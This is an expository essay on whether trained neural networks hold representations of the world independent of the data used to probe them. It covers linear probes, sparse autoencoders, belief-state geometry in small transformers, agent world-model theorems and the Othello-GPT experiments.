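# Whether trained models hold internal representations of the world that do not depend on the dataset used to examine them

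## What the question means and what would answer it

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. What it does with an input depends on its weights, the numbers that scale the connections between units. A training algorithm sets the weights by running millions or billions of examples through the network, measuring the error in the output and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it. The weights stay fixed once training ends, and anyone with a copy of the network can read them all, but on their own they explain very little. To find out what a network has learned about the world, researchers run data through it and look at what happens inside. This raises the question of whether the structures they find belong to the network or to the data they chose.

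### Weights, activations and features

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the transformer, the dominant design, does this. It first maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers that can be several thousand long. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, and each layer refines it by mixing in information from other tokens in the text. Researchers call the vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, including the residual stream. They differ between inputs such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", while the model's weights stay the same.

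A feature is a unit of internal representation. Neurons tend to respond to several kinds of thing at once (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025), so most researchers take a feature to be a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron. Each activation vector is a point in this space, and the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. This also allows for superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at a time.

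To separate overlapping features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network trained on the activations of the network under study. Its first layer turns an activation vector **x** into a longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer rebuilds **x** approximately as a sum, *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + …, where the *z*s are the coefficients and the **d**s are directions from a learned dictionary. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the method is still not neutral, because it assumes that features are sparse and lie along straight lines.

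### Fitting and scoring a probe

The other common tool is the probe, a small predictor trained to read a property of the world from a model's activations. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether probes could read a place's location from the activations its name produces in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta.

The complaint that a result "depends on the data" means something different for each of the three datasets in such a study. The training data are the text from which Llama-2 learned its weights, about two trillion tokens. The extraction data are what the researchers run through the trained model to find a representation, here part of a list of 39,585 place names with known coordinates. The test data are what they use to check the finding, here the names they held back.

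For each name, Gurnee and Tegmark saved the residual stream at every layer, on the last token of the name, and they fitted a separate probe for each layer. Stacking the vectors from one layer gives a matrix *A* with one row per place and one column per dimension of the residual stream (4,096 to 8,192 columns, depending on the size of the model). A second matrix *Y* holds the latitudes and longitudes. The probe is the matrix of coefficients *W* that minimises

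‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²,

and it has an exact solution, *W* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large coefficients, which matters because a predictor with thousands of free coefficients can memorise a good deal of its data. This method is ridge regression, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out one item at a time from the probe's own training set and seeing which value predicted the missing items best.

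The usual score is *R*², which equals one minus the ratio of two sums: the squared errors of the probe, and the squared errors one would make by guessing the average every time. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. (For a property that is simply present or absent there is a cheaper method, the difference-of-means direction: the average activation on inputs with the property minus the average on inputs without it.)

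The score is informative only on held-out items, and the choice of those items matters. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a model that has no map, only a separate feature for membership in each country. A probe could give each feature a coefficient equal to that country's latitude, which would place every city at the centre of its country. The score would be high, but the geographic information would come from the probe, not the model. Holding out a whole country would expose this, but holding out random cities would not, because the probe has been trained on other cities in the same countries.

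More flexible probes make the problem worse. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a network trained on the moves of a board game. If the network's activations were only a compressed list of the moves so far, a strong enough nonlinear probe could work out the position of the pieces from that list, even though the network had not. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which can compute much less on their own. Even a linear probe establishes only that the information is present in the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own method that this does not mean the model uses the information.

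### One trivial reading and three substantive ones

On one reading, a trained model plainly does hold something independent of the data used to examine it. Networks are deterministic functions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, and their weights are known exactly. The function from inputs to outputs is therefore fixed before anyone tests it, as are the activations that any given input would produce.

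But a network with random weights also computes a fixed function, though it has learned nothing, and so does a lookup table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, observe that one could write a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves, and that it would be unhelpful to credit the program with a model of the game. A fixed function therefore need not contain anything worth calling a representation of the world. Activation space also contains infinitely many directions, and the weights do not identify which ones matter.

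The question becomes a real one when it concerns the extraction data, the context or the training data.

The first question is whether two researchers extracting features from the same model would find the same ones if one used news articles and the other used chat logs. Some researchers, including Chughtai and Bushnaq, hold that a model has a true set of features. If so, a good method should find that set with either dataset. A mismatch would not immediately refute this view, because it can come from the method or from which features the data activated. For example, if the news articles contain no harmful requests, an SAE would probably not learn a dictionary entry for refusing such requests, even if the model has a feature for that.

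A separate question is whether the model uses the same code in every context. The direction that represents "further north" in a bare list of cities might also do so in the middle of a novel, in a German text, or after the user has said that the story takes place on an invented planet. Or the model might use different codes in different contexts, in which case a probe could be right about the data it was trained on and wrong about other data.

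Every learned representation depends causally on the training data, because the weights do. The interesting claim is that models trained on different data still arrive at the same representations, presumably because the data come from the same world. Testing this requires comparing more than one model.

None of these claims implies the others. A model might use a single code for location in every context, and any sensible extraction set might recover it, while a second model trained on other text has a code with a very different structure. Two models might also share a code that both use only when the text is about travel.

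### A definition of "world model"

Li and colleagues offer the most exact account of what one would be looking for. They start from a world *W*, which can be anything from a living room to a pair of numbers. An observation function α turns states of the world into data *X*, such as camera images or text. The network is a function from *X* to outputs *Y*, and one can cut it at some layer into two parts: *f*₁, which takes the data to the activations *Z*, and *f*₂, which takes the activations to the output. The activations contain a world model *M* if there are functions φ from *W* to *M* and *g* from *Z* to *M* such that

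φ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ α.

The definition requires two routes from the world to *M* to agree. The first uses φ to simplify the world directly. In the second, the network observes the world and processes what it observes, and *g* maps the resulting activations to *M*. Both φ and *g* must belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Usually *g* is a linear probe, and φ can be whatever a human labeller can judge quickly. Without this restriction, any network would satisfy the definition, since one could pick any *g* and let φ be whatever came out.

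The idea behind the equation is that *M* should be "a kind of homomorphic image" of the process behind the data. A homomorphism is a map that may throw away detail but keeps structure. Picture a robot that faces north, east, south or west and at every step turns a quarter-circle clockwise. Map north and south to 0, and east and west to 1. Half the information is gone, but the rule for turning survives: each turn changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so the current value is enough to work out the next. Now map north and east to 0, and south and west to 1. A turn from north goes from 0 to 0, while a turn from east goes from 0 to 1. The value 0 no longer settles what comes next, and this second map is not a homomorphism of the turning robot, although it discards no more than the first one did. (A map that kept all four directions apart would be an isomorphism.)

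Suppose a network reads a starting direction and a string of turn commands. It contains the first image if some linear function of its activations gives 0 when the robot faces north or south and 1 otherwise. The formal definition is looser than this example because Li and colleagues leave actions to later work. Their equation covers only states, so the north-and-east grouping would also satisfy it. A successful probe can therefore show that a network tracks the current state without showing that it has the rule for how that state changes.

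Three further conditions rule out trivial successes. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function reads *M* directly from the input. This matters for dataset-independence because if a linear map finds geography in the input itself, finding it again in the activations may be evidence about the text more than about the network. Li and colleagues think this is a real risk. Static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words it occurs with, already have directions for gender and for the relation between country and capital, and simple linear projections of the raw co-occurrence counts do nearly as well. They conclude that more work is needed before the maps Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2 can be called learned.

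Their other example is a theorem of Floris Takens about smooth systems with *n* dimensions. If a single quantity from such a system is recorded over time, a window of 2*n* + 1 successive readings generally contains a complete, smoothly distorted copy of the system. A network that receives these windows may seem to have learned the hidden dimensions when they were in its input from the start. When the input and activations differ too much in size for a fair comparison, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first part of the network with a random function as a control and testing whether a probe still succeeds.

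A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can recover it from the output either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative unsurprisingly contains information about sentiment, since sentiment is what it was trained to output.

Finally, a world model is *causal* if it affects what the network does. A network's activations might contain a good model of the world in one block, but if the rest of the network used only the other block, that model would not be causal. In the strictest case *M* determines the output completely, so that *f*₂ = φ₂ ∘ *g* for some function φ₂. Li and colleagues do not expect to find this in ChatGPT, so they settle for a weaker version in which *M* determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and others trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the sentiment of the review,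 and the researchers tested its effect with an intervention, an edit to the activations during processing. The network generated negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. A failed intervention is harder to interpret in transformers, because many layers share the residual stream and an effective edit may have to change several of them.

Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately, so a model can pass and still rely partly on rules of thumb. Li and colleagues also allow for *local* world models, which hold for a subset of the states of the world. They speculate that this is the most one can hope for in a general-purpose system. If they are right, we should not expect a language model to use a single code in every context.

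### Correspondence and use

Philosophers of mind reached similar requirements by asking what makes an inner state, in a brain or a machine, represent something outside it. One old proposal is structural correspondence, in which the relations among inner states mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that correspondence is far too weak a requirement by itself, because if any inner relation can count, almost anything can be matched, and that the system must also use the correspondence. Shea gives the example of a brain whose neurons differ slightly in colour, in a pattern that happens to match some relation among nearby objects. The colours represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

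Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this to language models and sets two conditions for use, or exploitation. Processing in the model must be causally sensitive to the inner relation, and the model's success at its task must depend on how well that relation matches its counterpart in the world. This is more than Li and colleagues require. If editing the vector for Poland changes which capital the model gives, then the vector affects the output, but the model may still not be responding to the distance or offset between that vector and others, which is where the supposed map would be.

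The second part is harder for models trained only on text. The way people use colour words resembles the relations among colours. If a model's activations for "turquoise" and "violet" are arranged like the colours, the arrangement may help the model only because it matches how the words are used, and the match with the colours would be a side effect. Williams proposes an experiment to separate these possibilities. "Australia" probably occurs in text more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so one could push the activations towards the true capitals or towards the common word pairs, and see which improves performance more.

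Whether an answer counts as a success depends on how the model was trained. Williams imagines that Poland quietly moves its capital to Kraków. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has succeeded if it was trained only to predict text, because people still write that, but it has made a mistake if further training rewarded true answers. Millière and Buckner use mistakes as evidence of representation. When a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers can check whether the probe reads "plural" from the activations, then edit the activations towards "singular". If the probe does read "plural" and the edit corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject, which a mere by-product of processing could not do.

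Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more confident that there is something to find. They hold that a trained network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the steps by which it computes over its learned representations, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. On this view, a proposed explanation must match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer, as well as predict the right outputs.

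This gives research a target, though perhaps less of one than it seems. Some chain of computation must exist because the network is a function, but this is the trivial reading again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that a human could understand the chain, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They grant that in some cases the network will have memorised its answers or combined faulty rules of thumb. Their measure of faithfulness is also relative to a distribution of data, so an explanation can match the activations on one set of inputs and fail on the next. Even if the network does contain explanations to be found, any particular explanation may therefore still depend on the dataset.

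### Five tests

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for counting an internal state as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use. It treats each as a matter of degree. The arguments above likewise give five tests for representations of the world, which are also best treated as matters of degree.

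1. The property is readable beyond simple baselines. A linear probe predicts it better from the activations than from the raw input, from static word embeddings or from a network with random weights.
2. The finding is valid on new data. It holds for test data that differ in kind from the extraction data, such as a country that the probe has never seen.
3. The model uses the representation. Editing it changes the output in the way that its supposed meaning predicts, and the effect is not due to some correlated property.
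4. The representation is stable across contexts. The same direction carries the same meaning when the prompt, the topic or the language changes.
5. Others can find it again, with a different method or different extraction data, or in a model that learned from different training data.

A model could pass the readability and use tests and still have a representation that works for only one kind of text. Those two tests help show whether the model has a world model at all, and the other three help show how independent that world model is of the data.

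## Theoretical arguments that good prediction requires a model of the world

Some researchers argue that any system that predicts or acts well enough must contain a model of the process it deals with, whatever its design. If they are right, we could expect a capable network to contain a world model even before choosing data to examine it. One group of arguments concerns predictors, and the other concerns agents that pursue goals.

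### What an optimal predictor has to keep track of

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and prints one symbol at each step. It prints 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise prints 0. After each symbol it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. Such a machine is a hidden Markov model, in which an observer sees the symbols but never the states.

An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 1 should now lean towards A. By Bayes' rule the probability of A becomes

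0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727.

The machine may then have switched, which lowers the probability to 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The best estimate of the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is therefore 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

The probabilities 0.682 for A and 0.318 for B are the observer's belief, a distribution over the hidden states. A count of the symbols so far would not be enough, because order matters: the sequence 1, 0 leaves the belief in A at 0.404, while 0, 1 leaves it at 0.505. The belief is enough. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same future, so a predictor can treat them alike. If they lead to different beliefs, their futures differ, and a predictor that merged them would lose accuracy. (For machines without any randomness, the Myhill-Nerode theorem makes a similar argument.)

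With more states the belief is a longer row of numbers, **η**, and the update after a symbol *x* is

**η**′ = **η***T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (**η***T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of printing *x* and moving from one state to another. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities in the new belief sum to one.

In the two-state machine, a belief *b* in A gives the forecast 0.3 + 0.5*b*. The belief can be calculated from the forecast, so finding the belief inside a network would only show that the network had computed its output. In other processes, different beliefs can give the same forecast. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 can be sure that the random bit comes next. One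 who sees 1, 0 cannot tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the fixed one. Both should give even odds on the next symbol, but for the symbol after that, the first observer should be certain of a 0, and the second should give it a probability of only 0.25. A system trained only to predict the next symbol therefore still has to distinguish the two histories, because they lead to different forecasts one step later.

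This reasoning amounts to a proof for recurrent networks, which carry a single state from each step to the next. It is weaker for transformers, because they can look back at the whole text at every position and so could, in principle, compute each prediction from scratch and discard everything else. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim as a hypothesis to test in transformers.

### Belief states inside small transformers

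Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs an observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on the symbols alone. They then ran every possible input through it and fitted a linear probe from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct belief for each input. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

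The regression itself could have produced the fractal, so several controls tested for this. The pattern appeared gradually over training. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs did about as well on the other 80%. When the labels were shuffled so that each input had another input's belief, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

For Mess3, as for the two-state machine, the next-symbol forecast already reflects the belief. To avoid this, the second experiment used a process that outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The full geometry of these beliefs was present in the activations of all layers together, but not in any single layer. The distances between beliefs in the transformer matched the true distances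 with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol forecasts. This meets the condition that Li and colleagues call emergence.

The 20% result suggests that the choice of extraction data hardly matters, and a single linear map worked for every input and position. But all the inputs came from the process the transformer was trained on, so neither result covers unfamiliar data. Shai and colleagues also did not intervene on the network, and they say they did not test whether it uses these states to carry out Bayesian updates.

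The theory also does not explain why a *linear* probe should work. Rick Goldstein chose the weights of a transformer by hand so that it predicts the three-bit process perfectly, but its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore determines which distinctions a network must keep, but not the format in which it represents them. The linear format was a finding about networks trained by gradient descent.

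### The geometry belongs to the process

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. A network sees only the sequences, so which model's beliefs should it represent? Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, answer that each process has a smallest description, whose beliefs have a geometry that is unique up to a linear transformation. They tested this on processes for which the smallest description is an odd one. One of them would need infinitely many states in an ordinary hidden Markov model, but the mathematics of a single quantum bit describes it in a few dimensions. (No quantum hardware is involved, since ordinary real numbers can store the description.)

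The networks' activations matched the smallest description. For all three processes tested, the angles between beliefs in the networks matched the theoretical angles with an *R*² of at least 0.99. For the two processes with no finite ordinary model, conventional approximations had an *R*² of only 0.36 to 0.56. Transformers and three kinds of recurrent network all learned the same geometry, which was absent from networks with random weights.

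This is evidence on the training-data reading of the question, and it supports, on a small scale, the hypothesis that separately trained models converge. But each comparison was between networks trained on data from the same process. The geometry reflects the process that generates the data, which includes how the world is turned into symbols. Bus timetables and novels about the same city come from different processes, so the theory doesn't predict that a model trained on the timetables and a model trained on the novels would share a representation of the city.

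An example with coins shows how much the mix of training data matters. Simplex (2025), the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, considers a network trained on tosses of 29 coins whose chances of heads run evenly from 1/30 to 29/30. Each training sequence comes from one coin, which is not identified. If the network is then tested on tosses of the fair coin, the best forecast for another head rises to about 0.66 after a single head, because the coin is now more likely to be one biased towards heads. The forecasts get worse before they get better, both in the theory and in Simplex's experiments. A network trained only on fair coins would stay at 0.5 throughout. Both networks receive the same test data and predict as well as their training allows, but they pass through different beliefs. Simplex suggests that language models do something similar on a larger scale when they use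 a prompt to infer what kind of source it came from.

### What accuracy leaves open

A transformer's architecture can shape its intermediate activations even when its final layers match the theory. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer's activations just after attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention adds up contributions from separate positions, whereas a true belief update depends on everything that came before. The closest approximation starts from the prior and adds an independent correction for each past symbol, with smaller corrections for more distant symbols. In the two-state machine, two 1s in a row would give 0.5 + 0.182 + 0.145 = 0.827 instead of the correct 0.781. For Mess3, this rule predicts a different fractal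 from the true one, and the intermediate activations resembled the predicted fractal. The layer after attention then turned it into the correct geometry. Probing only the intermediate activations would have revealed a systematic structure that was not the optimal belief.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found a stronger departure from the ideal. They ran five small hidden processes in parallel and merged the five outputs into one of 432 tokens, so that nothing in a token revealed its parts. A joint belief over the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of hidden states takes 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs take two dimensions each, or ten in all, and lose no information as long as the processes are independent. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and the five parts lay in nearly perpendicular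 subspaces. Larger networks with enough dimensions for the joint belief gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and representing them separately loses information. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise they stayed near ten, and with heavier noise they expanded later, as training further reduced the error. A network can therefore have a representation that is simpler than the process and slightly inaccurate for part or all of its training.

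Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a mechanism that could produce this pattern. In Bayesian learning, the cost of a solution after *n* training examples is roughly

*n*ℓ + λ log *n*,

where ℓ is its average error, λ measures its complexity, and the lowest cost wins. Take a simple solution whose error is higher by 0.01 and whose λ is lower by 5. At 1,000 examples it pays 10 for its errors and saves about 35 on complexity, so it wins. At 10,000 it pays 100 and saves only 46. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so the formula is a guide at best. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also stress that networks with equal training error can compute their outputs in different ways and behave differently on new kinds of data.

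Some of these results are compatible with stable representations. If training reliably favours simple, separated codes, different networks may develop the same format even though good prediction doesn't require it. That similarity would come from how networks learn, so a different architecture or a shorter training run could change it.

This work is hard to extend to real language models. The first experiments used processes with three to five hidden states, while the full belief for natural text would have more dimensions than any residual stream. A language model would have to compress that belief, and the theory does not yet predict which information it would keep. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for such shapes in a language model, but its test has no correct answers to compare against, because nobody can compute the right belief for a passage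 of ordinary prose.

### The good regulator theorem

The argument about agents goes back to cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of control systems. A regulator keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates.

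Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system with one fixed action (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025, *General agents contain world models*). Conant and Ashby count the table of these responses as a model of the system, even if every row contains the same action. If a room needs full heat whatever the weather, a switch stuck at "on" is a perfect regulator, and by this definition also a model of the weather. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models, since its definition covers systems that plainly have none. Li and colleagues add that its premises are unlikely to hold for real neural networks.

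Several works try to repair the good regulator theorem. johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds an information bottleneck, a limit on how much of its observations the regulator can carry forward, and argues that the best minimal regulator must build a model internally. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) restates the problem with the world and the regulator as two interacting computer programs. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that one can *interpret* any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. However, the same regulator may also fit an interpretation with a simpler model, and the model in the interpretation need not be the true environment. Such interpretations are therefore too easy to obtain to show that a trained model holds an internal representation of the world, as Shea argued of structural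 correspondences that a system does not use.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues consider a more demanding kind of competence than regulation. Their agent is a policy, a rule that maps a goal and the history so far to an action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can see which state it is in, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

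The theorem is that such a policy determines the probability *P* of moving from any state to any other under any action, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it. The robot can meet its goal by pushing the door ten times and having it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, but it must commit to one of these outcomes with its first move, say left for "at most" and right for "more than". At *r* = 6, "more than" is the better bet and wins with probability 0.65. At *r* = 7, "at most" is better and wins with probability 0.62. A competent robot therefore changes its choice between 6 and 7, which lets someone who has never seen the door infer that it opens about 70% of the time. A less competent robot may choose wrongly when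 the two bets are close, which makes the switching point less precise, and the bound accounts for this through δ.

Depth matters more than reliability here. For *P* = 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 50, the error is at most 0.11. Raising the failure rate to 50% increases this limit only to 0.14. Reducing the limit to 0.011 with the failure rate still at 10% takes a depth of about 5,000. For nearly perfect agents the error shrinks faster, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. The limit is less informative for rare events. At *P* = 0.01 and a depth of 50, the permitted error is 0.02, twice the event's probability, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

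The guarantee does not hold at a depth of one. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the state right after its next action, nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy. Such an agent has to identify the best action, but not how much better it is than the others.

No real agent is competent at every goal, so they also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the formal bound useless, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents whose choices are partly random, provided that δ is below one half. It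 also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough when the agent is deterministic.

The result supports independence from the training data more directly than anything in the work on belief states, because the bound holds however the agent learned. If two agents with different training are both competent in the same environment, the models recovered from them can differ by no more than the sum of their error bounds. The result also bears on whether the recovered model depends on the data used to extract it, which here are the goals given to the agent. The proof needs only a small set of goals, and other sets would also work.

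But the theorem is about the policy as a whole, and the recovered model may not exist anywhere inside the agent. Each bet is a separate run, and an observer gets the probability only by comparing the agent's choices across runs. A lookup table that listed the right first move for each bet would yield the same probability. Tables for every possible goal would be impossibly large, so a real agent presumably computes its choices from something more compact, but the proof does not establish this. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also does not specify the model's format, so it does not show whether an agent uses one internal code in every context.

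Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the true state, but the goals in the proof still refer to true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may be optimal without knowing the world. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, no such goal depends on the differences between states. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world one could recover in less extreme cases. A language model trained to predict text is in a similar position, because both its input and its target are observations. The argument from belief states still applies to it, but only for features of the world that affect the text.

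## Models trained on board games and simple programs

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the moves so far in a board game, together with the rules, determine a unique position. Researchers can therefore know the exact state of the game at every step, which nobody can do for the world behind a passage of ordinary text. They can train a small network on lists of moves, without ever giving it the board, and compare its activations with the true position after each move. They also control the training data and can test the network on positions that no real game would reach.

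### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so a list of moves does not directly show whose disc is on a given square.

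*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. The team included Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who later proposed the definition of a world model discussed above. The model's input was the list of moves so far, each written as a token such as "D3". There were 60 possible tokens, one for each square that is free at the start, and nothing in the input indicated that D3 is next to D4. One version learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 human championship games, with the rest held back for testing. Another learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the version trained on championship games and 0.01% for the one trained on random games, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

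To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the random training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then fitted 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. With nonlinear probes, the error fell from 26.2% on an untrained network to 1.7% on the one trained on random games. The untrained network gave the probes almost no usable information about colour, because guessing the colours at random would produce about the same error. Discs never leave the board, so the list of moves is enough to work out which squares are occupied. On average over a game, about 53% of squares are occupied, so identifying the empty squares correctly and guessing the colour of the rest would give an error of about 26.5%.

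Linear probes did little better on the trained network, with errors that never fell below 20%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the code for the board was nonlinear. This left open the possibility that the nonlinear probes were working out part of the board themselves, so the researchers also edited the activations. They took an unfinished game, chose one square and changed its state, which gave an altered board *B*′. They then adjusted the activation vector **x** in small steps,

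**x**′ = **x** − α ∂*L*/∂**x**,

where *L* is the probe's error measured against *B*′ and α is the size of the step, until the probe read *B*′. They repeated the edit at five successive layers. If the network uses the board that the probe reads, its predictions should now be the moves that are legal on *B*′. Without the edit, they differed from those moves by an average of 2.68 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. With the edit the average was 0.12.

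The same method worked on 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce, reducing the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is some of the study's best evidence for dataset-independence, because such boards were in neither the network's training data nor the data used to fit the probes. The code for one square could evidently combine with the codes for the others in ways that never occurred in either dataset.

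The training data still made a difference. In the network trained on championship games, the best nonlinear probes had an error of 9.4%. When the researchers edited one square at a time, the network trained on random games responded mainly to the squares that made a move legal, while the championship network responded to many others, presumably because experts choose moves for strategic reasons. The championship dataset was also about 180 times smaller, so the comparison does not separate the effects of expert play and fewer games.

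### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the same network does represent the board linearly, in terms of whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer. With "black", "white" and "empty", they were right only 75% of the time, about the same as guessing the colours.

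The first study found the board only with nonlinear probes because a linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour when the network stores whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose the network stores this as a number *s*, which is +1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *s* and *t* are equal, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white when they differ, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of *s* and *t* plus a constant. Any such sum has the same average over the two black cases as over the two white ones, so a linear probe cannot separate them, but a nonlinear probe can.

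The choice of extraction data could have hidden this too. A linear probe fitted only to black's turns distinguishes black discs from white almost perfectly on those turns, because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing there. On white's turns, its predictions are reversed. A researcher who had only black's turns would have found a real direction but wrongly labelled it as representing black discs.

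Edits also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear edits changed the predicted moves, and that the network began to use the board about halfway through its layers.

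Nearly all of this evidence comes from running games through the network, but one check used the weights directly. Multiplying a move's input vector by an attention head's weight matrices gives the vector that the head writes when it attends to that move in any game. For the move D3, this vector should point away from the probe's direction for "D3 is empty". Across the 60 squares, the average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. The probe's direction was learned from data, but once it is fixed, this similarity does not depend on which games are examined.

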